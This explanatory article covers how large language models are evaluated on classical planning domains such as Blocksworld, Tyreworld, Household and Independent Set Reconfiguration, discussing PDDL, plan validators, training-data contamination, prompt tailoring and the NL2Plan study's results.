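# Testing language models on Blocksworld, Tyreworld and household robot planning: domain choice, fairness and training-data contamination

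## Planning problems and how language models are tested on them

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program receives a description of a small world, a starting state and a goal, and has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Since 1998 researchers have compared such programs at the International Planning Competition (IPC), and its worlds have become the field's common benchmarks. They include one in which a robot arm stacks blocks and another in which an agent changes a tyre.

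Researchers now use the same worlds to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text. The worlds have exact rules, so a program can check every answer, and experimenters can make the problems as hard as they like. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sixty years of planning research as work towards software that can solve "a never-before-seen planning problem". But many of these worlds are old and public. If a model's training text includes the benchmark, the textbooks that discuss it and other people's solutions, a good score may partly reflect memorisation.

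### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld is the best-known of these worlds. In one example problem, there are three blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. Block C starts on block A, and A and B start on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Planning researchers usually describe tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which has separate descriptions for the **domain**, meaning the rules of the world, and the **problem**, meaning one particular task in that world. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) defines a domain by its types, predicates and actions, and a problem by its objects, initial state and goal.

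A **predicate** is a property or relation that is either true or false in a given state. Blocksworld needs five: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing on top of it, and not in the hand), the hand is holding a block, the hand is empty. A state is just the list of these facts that are currently true. There are four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another. Here is the first of them in PDDL:

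```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The variable `?x` stands for any block. The **precondition** lists what must be true before the action can happen: the block is clear, it is on the table, and the hand is empty. The **effect** lists what changes. One fact becomes true (the hand holds the block) and three become false. Every fact not listed in the effect stays the same.

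The problem file for the three blocks is short:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
         (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C))))
```

A **plan** is a sequence of actions that ends with the goal true. Each action's precondition must hold immediately before that action. The shortest plan for this problem has six steps.

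| Step | Action | Position of the blocks afterwards | Clear | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table | B, C | empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table | A, B | holds C |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table | A, B, C | empty |
| 3 | pick up B | A and C on the table | A, C | holds B |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table | A, B | empty |
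| 5 | pick up A | B on C; C on the table | B | holds A |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table | A | empty |

Gerald Sussman described the difficulty in this small problem in the 1970s. The goal has two parts, and a program that finishes one part before considering the other gets stuck. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to put B on C. If it puts B on C first, A ends up under both of them. The plan in the table works because it switches between the two parts. It moves C off A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

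### Planners and validators

A **classical planner** is a search program that takes any PDDL domain and problem and looks for a plan. It starts from the initial state, finds every action whose precondition holds there, and computes the states those actions lead to. It then repeats this from the new states until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. Three blocks can rest in 13 arrangements, so the search is trivial. Ten blocks can rest in almost 59 million, so a practical planner estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the ones that seem closest first.

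This procedure doesn't depend on what the names mean. If someone replaced "clear" with "purple" throughout both files, the planner would do exactly the same search. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that classical planners also offer two guarantees that language models lack, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that every plan the planner returns is valid. Completeness means that it will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory, which it may not have in practice.

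A language model can write a fluent plan that is illegal, so a **validator** has to check its output. The usual one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first developed to check several thousand competition plans. For a plan like the one above, a validator starts from the initial state, checks that the first action's precondition holds, applies the action's effects, and repeats this for each later action. The plan passes if every action can be executed and the final state meets the goal.

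People make mistakes even on small planning problems. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the same three-block problem as an example, but its printed plan stacks A on B and then picks up B in the fifth step. A validator would stop there because A is on top of B. The initial state also omits that the hand is empty, which is required before it can pick up any block.

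A validator accepts any legal plan that reaches the goal, even if it differs from the one in the answer key. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a test suite for language models, includes an example in which GPT-4 took six steps to solve a Blocksworld problem that needs four, moving one block unnecessarily. The plan still counted as a success.

### Writing the plan or writing the rules

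Researchers test language models on these worlds in two quite different ways.

In **direct planning**, the language model writes the plan itself. In PlanBench, for example, the prompt gives the rules of Blocksworld in plain English, one solved example, and a new problem. A small program translates the model's reply into PDDL actions, and VAL checks them. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems. Corrêa and colleagues put the PDDL files straight into the prompt instead of describing the problem in English. On 360 problems, many of them far larger, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three classical planners solved 234. Language models no longer simply fail at direct planning, so it is now more interesting to ask how much of their success comes from memory.

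In **domain generation**, the language model writes the PDDL domain from a description in ordinary language, and a classical planner then finds the plan. Usually the model also writes the problem file, as in Gestrin and colleagues' NL2Plan. In an intermediate approach, people supply the domain and the model translates only the problem. Tantakoun and colleagues count about 30 papers that do this, compared with 15 that generate only domains and 15 that generate both.

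When a model generates the domain, its rules may be wrong, and the planner guarantees a correct plan only for the rules it receives. Suppose a model writes the pick-up action above but omits the condition that the block must be clear. The three-block problem now has a four-step solution: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A from underneath the other two, and stack it on B. This satisfies both halves of the goal, but C is still on A, so the blocks form a closed ring. A validator using the faulty domain would accept this plan. To catch the mistake, a researcher needs a **reference domain**, a human-written version of the rules against which to check the plan or the generated domain.

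Remembering training data helps a model differently in the two kinds of test. A direct-planning prompt normally contains the rules, so having seen the domain file before helps little, but having seen plans, or a recipe for making them, could help a lot. Blocksworld has a very simple recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This always works and involves almost no search. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used it, judging by the reasoning text the model produces before its answer. The plan alone cannot show whether a model worked out the recipe or learned it from a textbook.

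In domain generation, the model writes the domain file and a planner finds the plans, so memorized plans barely help the model. However, a model that has memorized the public Blocksworld domain file can complete most of the task before reading the description. Giving it a new arrangement of blocks doesn't prevent this, because the same file covers every arrangement.

### Three levels of contamination

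**Contamination** means that a model's training data contains test material or close variants of it. For planning tests, it helps to distinguish three levels.

1. The training data contains the domain file: the predicates and actions of Blocksworld, but no particular task.
2. The training data contains a particular problem, such as the three blocks with C on A, without a plan for it.
3. The training data contains the problem together with its solution.

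Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, draw a similar distinction for language benchmarks, where human annotators label texts according to written guidelines. A model may have seen the guidelines, the raw texts, or the texts with their labels. Sainz and colleagues regard the last case as the worst, because an experiment is void if the test set's labels are in the training data. The parallel fits direct planning well, with the domain file as the guidelines and the plan as the label. In domain generation, however, the model must produce the domain file, so having seen that file, which looks like the mildest exposure, amounts to having seen the answer.

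Some levels are also easier to remove than others. A short program can generate thousands of new Blocksworld problems, which removes all or nearly all of the second and third levels but leaves the first. There is some evidence that the first level matters outside planning too. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that for GPT-2 Large, training on other material from the same domain often helped as much as training on the test data itself. GPT-2 Large is small by present standards and the result may not carry over to larger models, but it is a reason to be wary of treating new problems in a familiar domain as uncontaminated.

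Researchers disagree about how closely training text must match a test item to count as contamination. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) counts a reworded copy, but acknowledges that others disagree because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the wording has changed. PlanBench identifies blocks by colour, while the example above uses letters. A search of the training data for the exact text of a PlanBench problem could therefore miss the same arrangement with lettered blocks, even though anyone who had memorised the solution to one could solve the other by swapping the names.

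**General world knowledge** is different from memorised planning files. A model can learn from ordinary text about kitchens that a household robot must open the fridge before taking out the milk, without having seen any planning file. Using such knowledge is a legitimate way to do the task, and NL2Plan relies on it openly. But it makes the results harder to interpret, and Valmeekam and colleagues complain that planning is hard to distinguish from retrieval on common-sense tasks. World knowledge should still carry over to a newly written household domain, whereas a memorised file may not.

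Details of a planning domain can sometimes help distinguish common sense from memory of the domain file. A model could use common sense to infer that pulling a block out from under another is a bad idea. But whoever wrote the Blocksworld domain chose to treat lifting a block off the table and lifting it off another block as two separate actions with different names. A model that makes the same choice unprompted has quite possibly seen the file.

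### Terms for the design of a test

Contamination happens during a model's training, but researchers can also spoil a test by how they build prompts and choose domains. Four more terms cover this second problem and the usual precautions.

A **development domain** is one that researchers use while writing and adjusting their prompts. Gestrin and colleagues used Logistics, a world of trucks, planes and packages. Researchers exclude the development domain from the test because prompts adjusted repeatedly against one benchmark come to fit that benchmark, much as if the test had leaked. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes the same point about whole research fields, whose methods gradually adapt to the benchmarks everyone uses.

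A **held-out domain** is a test domain that researchers choose because neither the model nor the prompt designers are likely to have used it.

**Obfuscation** replaces the names in a domain with misleading words or random strings and leaves the logic unchanged. In PlanBench's misleading version of Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack" and an empty hand becomes "harmony".

**Tailoring** means wording a task description, knowingly or not, so that it suits the method under test. It can be as slight as mentioning, in a description of Blocksworld, that the hand must be empty before it lifts anything, which gives away one of the three preconditions of the pick-up action. To guard against this, Gestrin and colleagues took their domain descriptions from earlier papers and made no changes except deletions.

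## Blocksworld, Tyreworld, Household and the other test domains

How much a model could have memorised depends first on the domain researchers choose. Blocksworld has been in print since the 1970s, whereas Household dates from 2023. A program can generate endless new Blocksworld problems, but Tyreworld has just one standard problem for each number of flat tyres.

### Blocksworld

Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann's *PDDL Generators* tentatively traces Blocksworld to Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. Sussman's planning paper followed in 1974. The collection contains programs that generate problems for some 60 domains, with notes on where many of the domains came from.

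Researchers have since written the same world down in several ways. The version with four actions and a robot hand was used in the 2000 competition. Another version has no hand and three actions, which move a block from the table onto a block, from a block onto the table, or from one block to another. Gerevini and Schubert, in *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners*, reprint a version with a single action, "puton", from the problem suite of UCPOP, a 1990s planner. A model given only a plain description of block stacking could therefore reasonably produce one, three or four actions, so producing the standard four hints that it has memorized the file.

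Blocksworld is difficult because its goals interfere with each other, as in the three-block problem. *Benchmark Problems*, an overview of planning test sets, gives this as one reason the domain has long been part of any evaluation. It adds that everybody knows Blocksworld and that one can always make it harder by adding blocks. Finding some plan is easy, though, because putting every block on the table first always works. No mistake can leave a planner permanently stuck either, since stacking undoes unstacking and putting down undoes picking up. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) notes that most benchmark problems then in use were reversible in this way.

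Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, chose Blocksworld because it is a simple common-sense domain with a long history in planning. Only about 3% of the plans from two versions of GPT-3 and BLOOM, language models of the time, were valid. The same group's PlanBench started with 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 from Logistics, according to *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025). PlanBench's renamed version of Blocksworld is called Mystery Blocksworld.

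### Tyreworld

In Tyreworld an agent has to change a wheel. The basic problem, called "fixit", starts with the punctured wheel on the car and a wrench, a jack, a pump and an intact but uninflated spare in the closed boot. The agent must fit the spare, inflate it, tighten its nuts, put everything else back in the boot and close it. This takes 19 steps with the actions that Gerevini and Schubert reprint.

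| Steps | Actions | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Open the boot; fetch the wrench, jack, pump and spare | Boot open before anything comes out |
| 6 | Inflate the spare | Pump in hand |
| 7 | Loosen the nuts | Wrench in hand, hub on the ground |
| 8 | Jack up the hub | Jack in hand |
| 9 | Undo the nuts | Nuts loose, hub off the ground |
| 10 | Remove the flat wheel | Nuts off, hub off the ground |
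| 11 | Put on the spare | Old wheel off, hub off the ground |
| 12 | Do up the nuts | Wrench and nuts in hand, hub off the ground |
| 13 | Jack down the hub | Hub off the ground |
| 14 | Tighten the nuts | Wrench in hand, hub on the ground |
| 15–19 | Put away the wheel and three tools; close the boot | Boot open until the last step |

Tyreworld requires little search, but there are many ways to get the order of steps wrong. For example, the planner can loosen the nuts only while the hub is on the ground and remove them only while it is jacked up. *Synthesizing Customized Planners from Specifications* calls Tyreworld a benchmark "with complex causal structure". Some classical planners first work out a sensible order for the goals. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) gives that order: inflate the spares, mount them, tighten the nuts, put the flat wheels and tools away, close the boot. In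 a planner that already ordered its goals this way, the paper's more elaborate analysis of intermediate steps added computing time and had almost no benefit.

Tyreworld is also a demanding test of domain generation because the 19-step plan uses each of the domain's 13 actions at least once. If a model omits one essential effect or writes one impossible precondition, the planner cannot find a plan.

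The computer scientist Stuart Russell designed the Tyreworld domain. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* cites Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook for it, while McCluskey, Cresswell and colleagues cite a 1989 work by Russell. The version in Gerevini and Schubert comes from the UCPOP suite and has 14 actions, including an extra one called "cuss", which has no preconditions and whose only effect is that the agent is no longer annoyed. Jana Koehler later adapted the domain for several flat tyres, and Seipp and colleagues took it from the IPP planner's domain collection.

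*Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) prints a PDDL version of Tyreworld for use with today's models. It is essentially a file that has been circulating since the 1990s. The new version drops the "cuss" action and replaces the older file's negations with separate predicates such as "closed" and "not-inflated". The other 13 action names are the same, including "do-up" and "jack-down", and so is the fixit problem, apart from the names of some objects.

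Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) call Tyreworld an IPC domain in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, but the records don't support this. The CSU Planning Repository's *AIPS98 Problems and Domains* lists Grid, Gripper, Logistics, Movie, Mprime and Mystery for the first competition, in 1998. Seipp and colleagues also place Assembly there, but neither source lists Tyreworld for that competition. In their notes, Seipp and colleagues name the competitions that used Blocksworld, Logistics, Gripper and Barman, but for Tyreworld they name only Russell, Koehler and the IPP collection.

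*Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014) describes a competition domain with almost the same name, "Tireworld", from the probabilistic track of 2006. In Tireworld, a car drives from city to city, loses a tyre with 40% probability on each move, and can fit a spare with a 50% chance of success. The domain has three actions and no jack, nuts or pump. Someone may have confused the two, or may have used "IPC domain" loosely for any old planning benchmark. The difference hardly matters for contamination, because Tyreworld has been public for as long as the competition domains and is in the same collections.

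Seipp and colleagues' Tyreworld generator has no random element, and its only setting is the number of tyres. Anyone who wants new problems can only make larger ones or write them by hand.

Several studies have had language models plan directly in the domain. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved every test problem, while GPT-4 and the smaller o1-mini failed on all but the simplest. *TwoStep* (2024) instead uses a language model to divide the work between two agents and a classical planner to plan for each agent.

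### Household and the 2023 study by Guan and colleagues

Guan and colleagues used Tyreworld for domain generation, along with Logistics and their own domain, Household. They describe Household as similar to two established benchmarks, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, but with more varied actions and stricter physical rules. Li and colleagues' survey describes both benchmarks. VirtualHome (2018) pairs descriptions of household activities with step-by-step programs. People wrote 2,821 of these, averaging 11.6 steps, and a simulator produced another 5,193. ALFWorld (2021) is a text version of ALFRED, an older benchmark in which a simulated robot sees a room and does chores, such as moving a pan from the stove to the dining table. ALFWorld models its rooms in the style of PDDL.

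The robot in Household has 22 skills. It can drive to a piece of furniture, pick things up and put them down, stack and unstack them, and open and close furniture and small containers. It can also switch appliances on and off, slice, mash, wash and wipe, heat food in a microwave or a pan, and vacuum a carpet. The rules are based on real one-armed robots, Spot and Fetch.

The Household robot has one gripper, so it can't open the fridge while holding a mug. It also can't take food out of a lunch box inside the fridge, where its arm has too little room, although it can when the box is on the kitchen counter. People do all of this without thinking, so ordinary text about kitchens steers a model towards a rule for opening the fridge that doesn't require an empty gripper. The prompt stated the restrictions once, in general terms, and the model had to work out which of the 22 actions each one affected.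 The older domains don't require this kind of inference. In Tyreworld, for example, the agent at one point carries a wrench, a pump, the nuts and two wheels at once.

In May 2023, Guan and colleagues ran the experiments, in which the models wrote each domain one action at a time. Each prompt contained instructions, two Blocksworld actions as examples of the format, a description of the domain, a description of one action, and an initially empty list of the predicates defined so far. The model wrote the PDDL for that action and explained each new predicate in English. After the last action, it went through all the actions again with the full list. This helped because a predicate that the model invents for a late action can matter to an early one. For example, the model may not consider that furniture can be closed until it has to describe opening it.

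Graduate students who knew PDDL then corrected the results, and each correction counted as an error. GPT-4 made 59 errors in writing 41 actions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo made at least 350 in writing the same actions. In the table, a literal is a single condition or effect, and "at least" marks domains that were too messy for an exact count.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo errors |
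|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |

Only three of GPT-4's errors were in PDDL syntax, partly because the study didn't count the most common syntax mistakes, which simple scripts had already caught and sent back. The rest were mistakes about the world. When GPT-4 modelled picking an object up from a piece of furniture, it left out the condition that nothing is stacked on top of the object. This condition is called "clear" in Blocksworld, the domain the prompt's examples came from. In another action, GPT-4 required an object to be on a cutting board and directly on the furniture at the same time.

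Per hundred parameters and literals, GPT-4 made about four errors in Logistics, four in Tyreworld, and twenty in Household, the new domain. It may have remembered the two public domains, which could explain the gap. But Household is also larger and has the unusual rules, so it would probably have produced more errors even if all three domains had been new. GPT-3.5 Turbo must also have had some exposure to the old files, yet its error rate was high in every domain.

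The experts explained the errors to GPT-4 in plain English, and it corrected all of them. Correcting the 56 factual errors took 59 messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not correct all the same errors and sometimes introduced new ones. Guan and colleagues then tested three ways of planning on 27 Household tasks and 21 Logistics tasks, but did not test planning in Tyreworld.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
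|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan, with up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| A classical planner uses the corrected GPT-4 domain | 95% | 100% |

The study's abstract reports 48 solved tasks, but 48 is the number attempted. The success rate in Household was 95%, so at least one task must have failed, and Guan and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in translating the user's instruction into a PDDL goal. More importantly, the planner used domains that experts had already checked and corrected. The 95% therefore shows that experts could repair GPT-4's domains, but it doesn't measure how well those domains would have worked as first written.

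Some instructions required an order that the domain's predicates could not express, such as bringing a fork before a plate. The one advantage of GPT-4's own plans was that they always followed this order, even when they were otherwise illegal.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,044 robot planning tasks in PDDL, and the best model failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of them. The tasks are different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a direct-planning score of 15% is out of date. Guan and colleagues printed the generated actions for Household and their corrections in an appendix and released the code, so any model trained since then may have seen the domain.

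### Logistics, Gripper and Barman

In **Logistics**, trucks carry packages within cities and aircraft carry them between cities. The six actions are loading and unloading a truck, loading and unloading an aircraft, driving, and flying. Manuela Veloso wrote the first version, and Bart Selman and Henry Kautz wrote the version for the 1998 competition. In **Gripper**, which Koehler contributed to the same competition, a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. Gripper's generator, like Tyreworld's, has no random element, so there is one problem for each number of balls. A variant called Grippers has several robots and more than two rooms.

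Gripper and Logistics are very easy for classical planners. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal as if facts, once true, stayed true, so that a truck still counts as being in the place it has just left. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) analysed how good this estimate is in 30 benchmark domains and put Gripper and Logistics in the easiest classes, where following the estimate leads almost straight to the goal. Yet GPT-4 solved none of Guan and colleagues' Logistics tasks by itself. Difficulty for a language model evidently differs from difficulty for a planner, so a ranking of domains made for planners is a poor guide when choosing tests for models.

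**Barman**, from the 2011 and 2014 competitions, has a robot mixing cocktails with shot glasses and a shaker. It is difficult because it has so many rules. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) count 109 preconditions and effects in Barman and 14 in Grippers. They asked GPT-5-mini, a small model, to write each domain in one attempt. Its Grippers domains solved every test problem and its Barman domains solved none. Even a few missing conditions can make a domain fail. After several rounds of automatic correction, the Barman domains contained 93% of the reference preconditions and 92% of the effects, but still solved only a third of the problems.

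### Why researchers keep using the same domains

Researchers reuse established domains mostly because it is convenient. Someone has already written and debugged the PDDL, so a researcher starts with a working reference domain. Seipp and colleagues' generators supply as many problems as anyone wants, at least where the domain allows variety, and for Blocksworld they go up to 200 blocks. PlanBench adds templates that turn the PDDL into English. A researcher who introduces a new domain has to create all of this and has no earlier scores to compare with.

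Papers from 2026 still reuse established domains. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, written for that year's ICAPS planning conference, Saraiva and Kirste used Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, a competition domain from 2002. They point out that their selection resembles earlier work. They generated 2,550 problems with standard generators and took the English wording for Blocksworld and Logistics from PlanBench. Liu and colleagues used ten competition domains, including Grippers and Barman, and copied the set-up of a 2024 study to compare their method with the earlier one.

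Reusing the same domains makes sense because, if every paper invented its own, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better method or an easier test. But the files, generators and published solutions that make a domain convenient also put it into training data. Some of the domains have also become too easy. In Saraiva and Kirste's test, the model received the domain and only had to write the problem file, and one open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, got all 850 Blocksworld problems right, up to 20 blocks. If every method scores 100% on a test, the scores can't be used to compare them. For part of their evaluation, Gestrin and colleagues added a domain from outside the usual set, Independent Set Reconfiguration, a puzzle about moving tokens on a graph.

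### What these domains leave out

None of the six domains includes **uncertainty**. Every action has exactly its stated effect, so a wheel change in Tyreworld always works, whereas one in the 2006 Tireworld fails half the time. None includes **partial observation** either, so the planner always knows the whole state. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this about Household, where the robot must have explored the whole house and perceived everything correctly before it starts planning. A real robot looking for a mug would have to open cupboards and change its plan according to what it found.

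Time and numbers are missing too. The Household robot can heat food, but not for three minutes or to 70 degrees. PDDL has been able to express such things since the version for the 2002 competition added numerical variables and actions with durations, as *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains. There are also plenty of benchmarks, such as Matchcellar in Seipp and colleagues' collection, in which an agent has to mend a fuse while a match is still burning.

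Irreversible mistakes are rare in these domains, although Household has a few because some actions, such as slicing a tomato, can't be undone. In Spanner, another domain in the same collection, almost all mistakes are irreversible. A worker collects spanners in a shed, can't go back once outside, and can use each spanner only once, so the task becomes impossible if the worker leaves with too few.

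Guan and colleagues restricted the language further. If GPT-4 used "forall", the PDDL keyword for a condition that applies to every object of a given type, a script prompted it to express the rule more simply.

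## One evaluation in detail: NL2Plan

NL2Plan, a system that Gestrin and colleagues presented in 2024, takes a few sentences of ordinary English and returns a plan or the message "No plan found". Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the object types and a description of every action, and experts corrected the domains it wrote. NL2Plan requires neither that input nor expert corrections.

Gestrin and colleagues tested NL2Plan on only 15 tasks, using GPT-4, which is long out of date. The study is still worth examining in detail because they openly raised concerns about both contamination and tailoring, and documented what they did about each.

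### How the system works

NL2Plan has six steps. GPT-4 first lists the types of object in the task, such as trucks and packages, and then arranges them in a hierarchy, so that trucks and planes both count as vehicles. In the third step it lists the possible actions in English, and in the fourth it writes each action in PDDL, inventing predicates as it needs them and going through the whole list twice, as in Guan and colleagues' study. The fifth step produces the problem file, and in the sixth a classical planner searches for a plan. After each of the first five steps, a second copy of GPT-4 can review the result against a checklist, and the first copy may then revise its work once. During the fourth and fifth steps, a script also checks for formal errors, such as undefined predicates.

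The script found at least one such error in 78% of the actions. The reviewer was less reliable. It commented on about half of the actions, and about a fifth of that advice would have made the action worse. Early tests had shown that GPT-4 tended to accept bad advice, so the worked examples in the prompts include some bad advice for it to reject. With all this checking, a full run used about 102,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), compared with 630 when GPT-4 simply wrote a plan.

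### Safeguards against tailoring

Gestrin and colleagues used Logistics as their only development domain. They also wrote the prompts with GPT-4-1106-preview and ran the test on a different version, the default GPT-4. Changing the domain is the more valuable precaution, because two versions of GPT-4 probably share many quirks.

The separation isn't perfect, because the fourth step builds on Guan and colleagues' program, as Gestrin and colleagues acknowledge in the notes to their code. That program comes from a study that tested Tyreworld and Household, so any adjustments its designers made for those two domains may have carried over into NL2Plan. The effect is probably small, because Gestrin and colleagues rewrote the prompts.

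Following its rule of only removing information from earlier descriptions, NL2Plan cut the type definitions and action specifications from Guan and colleagues' Blocksworld, Tyreworld and Household texts. The example below shows the change for Tyreworld.

| Information in the Tyreworld description | Before (Guan and colleagues) | After (NL2Plan) |
|---|---|---|
| The job is to swap a flat tyre for a spare | yes | yes |
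| Outline of the work: get the wrench, jack and pump out of the boot, undo the nuts, jack up the hub, take off the tyre, do up the spare | yes | yes |
| The robot can carry any number of things | yes | yes |
| Every hub has a single nut | yes | yes |
| Definitions of the object types | yes | no |
| A separate description of each of the 13 actions | yes | no |

The remaining paragraph still mentions five of the 13 actions, although it puts undoing the nuts before jacking up the hub, the opposite of the order the PDDL file requires. GPT-4 has to supply the other eight itself: opening and closing the boot, inflating the spare, loosening and tightening the nuts, putting on the wheel, lowering the hub, and putting things away. It also has to supply nearly all the preconditions and effects.

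A rule like this stops researchers from adding hints, but it doesn't remove existing ones. Real wheels have four or five nuts, so the remark about the single nut describes a simplification in the PDDL file. Guan and colleagues included that remark in a text they wrote for a language model to turn into PDDL.

The rule also covers only the domain descriptions. Gestrin and colleagues wrote the individual tasks themselves, and NL2Plan reads each task together with the description. Their Household tasks include statements that a cabinet is not opened, a potato is not sliced and a pizza is "not pickupable". These statements are almost predicates already, so GPT-4 got part of the domain's vocabulary from the task.

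The model has to supply whatever the description leaves out, either from general knowledge of cars or from a memorised Tyreworld file. Words like "hub", "boot" and "do up" also appear in that file and could help a model recall it. A shorter description therefore reduces the risk of tailoring but gives a contaminated model more opportunity to use what it memorised. To address this, the study needed a domain that GPT-4 had not seen.

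### Independent Set Reconfiguration

Gestrin and colleagues chose **Independent Set Reconfiguration (ISR)**, a puzzle about graphs. A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, with lines between some of them. A set of vertices is independent if no two of them are joined by a line. The puzzle is to turn one independent set into another by replacing one vertex at a time, keeping the set independent after every replacement.

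Here is a graph with four vertices in a row:

```
a --- b --- c --- d
```

Suppose the starting set is {a, c} and the target is {b, d}. Replacing c with d gives {a, d}, which is independent, and replacing a with b then gives {b, d}. The opposite order fails because replacing a with b first gives {b, c}, and b and c are neighbours.

A move's precondition should be that the incoming vertex has no neighbours in the current set, except possibly the vertex that is about to leave. That exception is easy to miss, and this small example needs it. The vertex d is a neighbour of c, which is still in the set when the planner checks the precondition. Without the exception, the rule would forbid the first move and the puzzle would have no solution. The rule also has to cover all the neighbours of a vertex, however many there are, which is easiest to write with "forall", a keyword that NL2Plan allows.

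Gestrin and colleagues thought GPT-4's training data likely included the PDDL for Blocksworld, Tyreworld and ALFWorld (which Household is partly modelled on). They thought the PDDL version of ISR was "probably" too recent and too niche to be included. They cite a 2023 paper by Remo Christen and eight co-authors for that version, and took their English description of ISR from the paper's introduction.

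*Core Challenge 2022* (2022), a collection of solver descriptions from August 2022, includes an earlier PDDL version of ISR, written both with a single "move" action and with the move split in two. OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, so this version and the later one probably both came too late to be included. The 2022 version would also have been a poor file to copy, because NL2Plan needs general rules with variables. The 2022 programmers found it more effective to write out every possible move on a particular graph.

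But Household was also new by the same dates. Guan and colleagues published it in May 2023, so GPT-4's training data probably included similar domains but not Household itself. The mathematics behind ISR is older than its PDDL. *Core Challenge 2023* (2023) cites work from 2011 on the complexity of reconfiguration problems, so the training data may well have included explanations of the puzzle.

The same report lists Jendrik Seipp, one of NL2Plan's authors, among the developers of a planner for ISR, and he also co-wrote the 2023 paper. That probably explains why the team thought of this rather obscure puzzle. It also means they already knew what a good PDDL version looked like, and they used this knowledge in a second version of the test.

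In this version, **assisted ISR**, Gestrin and colleagues added two sentences to the description. They asked GPT-4 to model a replacement as two actions, "remove" and "add", that had to alternate, as in the 2023 paper's domain. They wanted to show that a user can steer NL2Plan through the wording of the request, and they marked the addition clearly. However, the addition breaks the remove-only rule, and the three assisted ISR tasks count towards the headline score.

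### Results

Each domain had an easy, a medium and a hard task, which required at least four, eight and twelve actions respectively. For comparison, GPT-4 was given the same descriptions and tasks, told "Let's think step by step", and wrote the plans directly.

| Domain | NL2Plan | Step-by-step prompting | Extra help for NL2Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | none |
| Tyreworld | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | hand-written additions to the domain for the medium and hard tasks |
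| Household | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | hand-written additions to the domain for the medium and hard tasks |
| ISR | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | none |
| Assisted ISR | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | two sentences about how to model the actions |
| Total | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 | |

NL2Plan solved both of the tasks that step-by-step prompting solved, and eight more. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of all eight favouring NL2Plan would be 1 in 256. That calculation assumes the tasks are independent, which they aren't, but NL2Plan also scored higher in every row of the table. Gestrin and colleagues classed two other plans from step-by-step prompting as questionable, including one that loosened a nut that was already loose. Counting those as successes would raise its score from 2 to 4. With the GPT-4 of 2024, NL2Plan does seem better than this simple method.

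Without a planner, GPT-4 mostly failed by breaking the rules. For example, it lifted a whole stack of blocks at once and opened a lunch box inside the fridge. The problem file was wrong in all five of NL2Plan's failures, and the domain was also wrong in three.

- **Tyreworld, hard.** The problem file stated that the boot was open when it was closed. The domain also required the robot to have a jack before it could lower the car, although it should get the jack back by lowering it.
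- **Household, medium.** The robot had to move a potato from a lunch box in the fridge to a plate. GPT-4 didn't use the predicates for opening things properly, and it classed the plate as a small object instead of a container.
- **Household, hard.** The task was to heat a pizza in a pan. While revising its answer, GPT-4 wrote that various facts "remain the same" instead of listing them again, and most of the starting state disappeared.
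- **ISR, medium and hard.** GPT-4 recorded each line of the graph in one direction only. The domain also contained a version of the trap described above, so that no vertex could ever replace its own neighbour.

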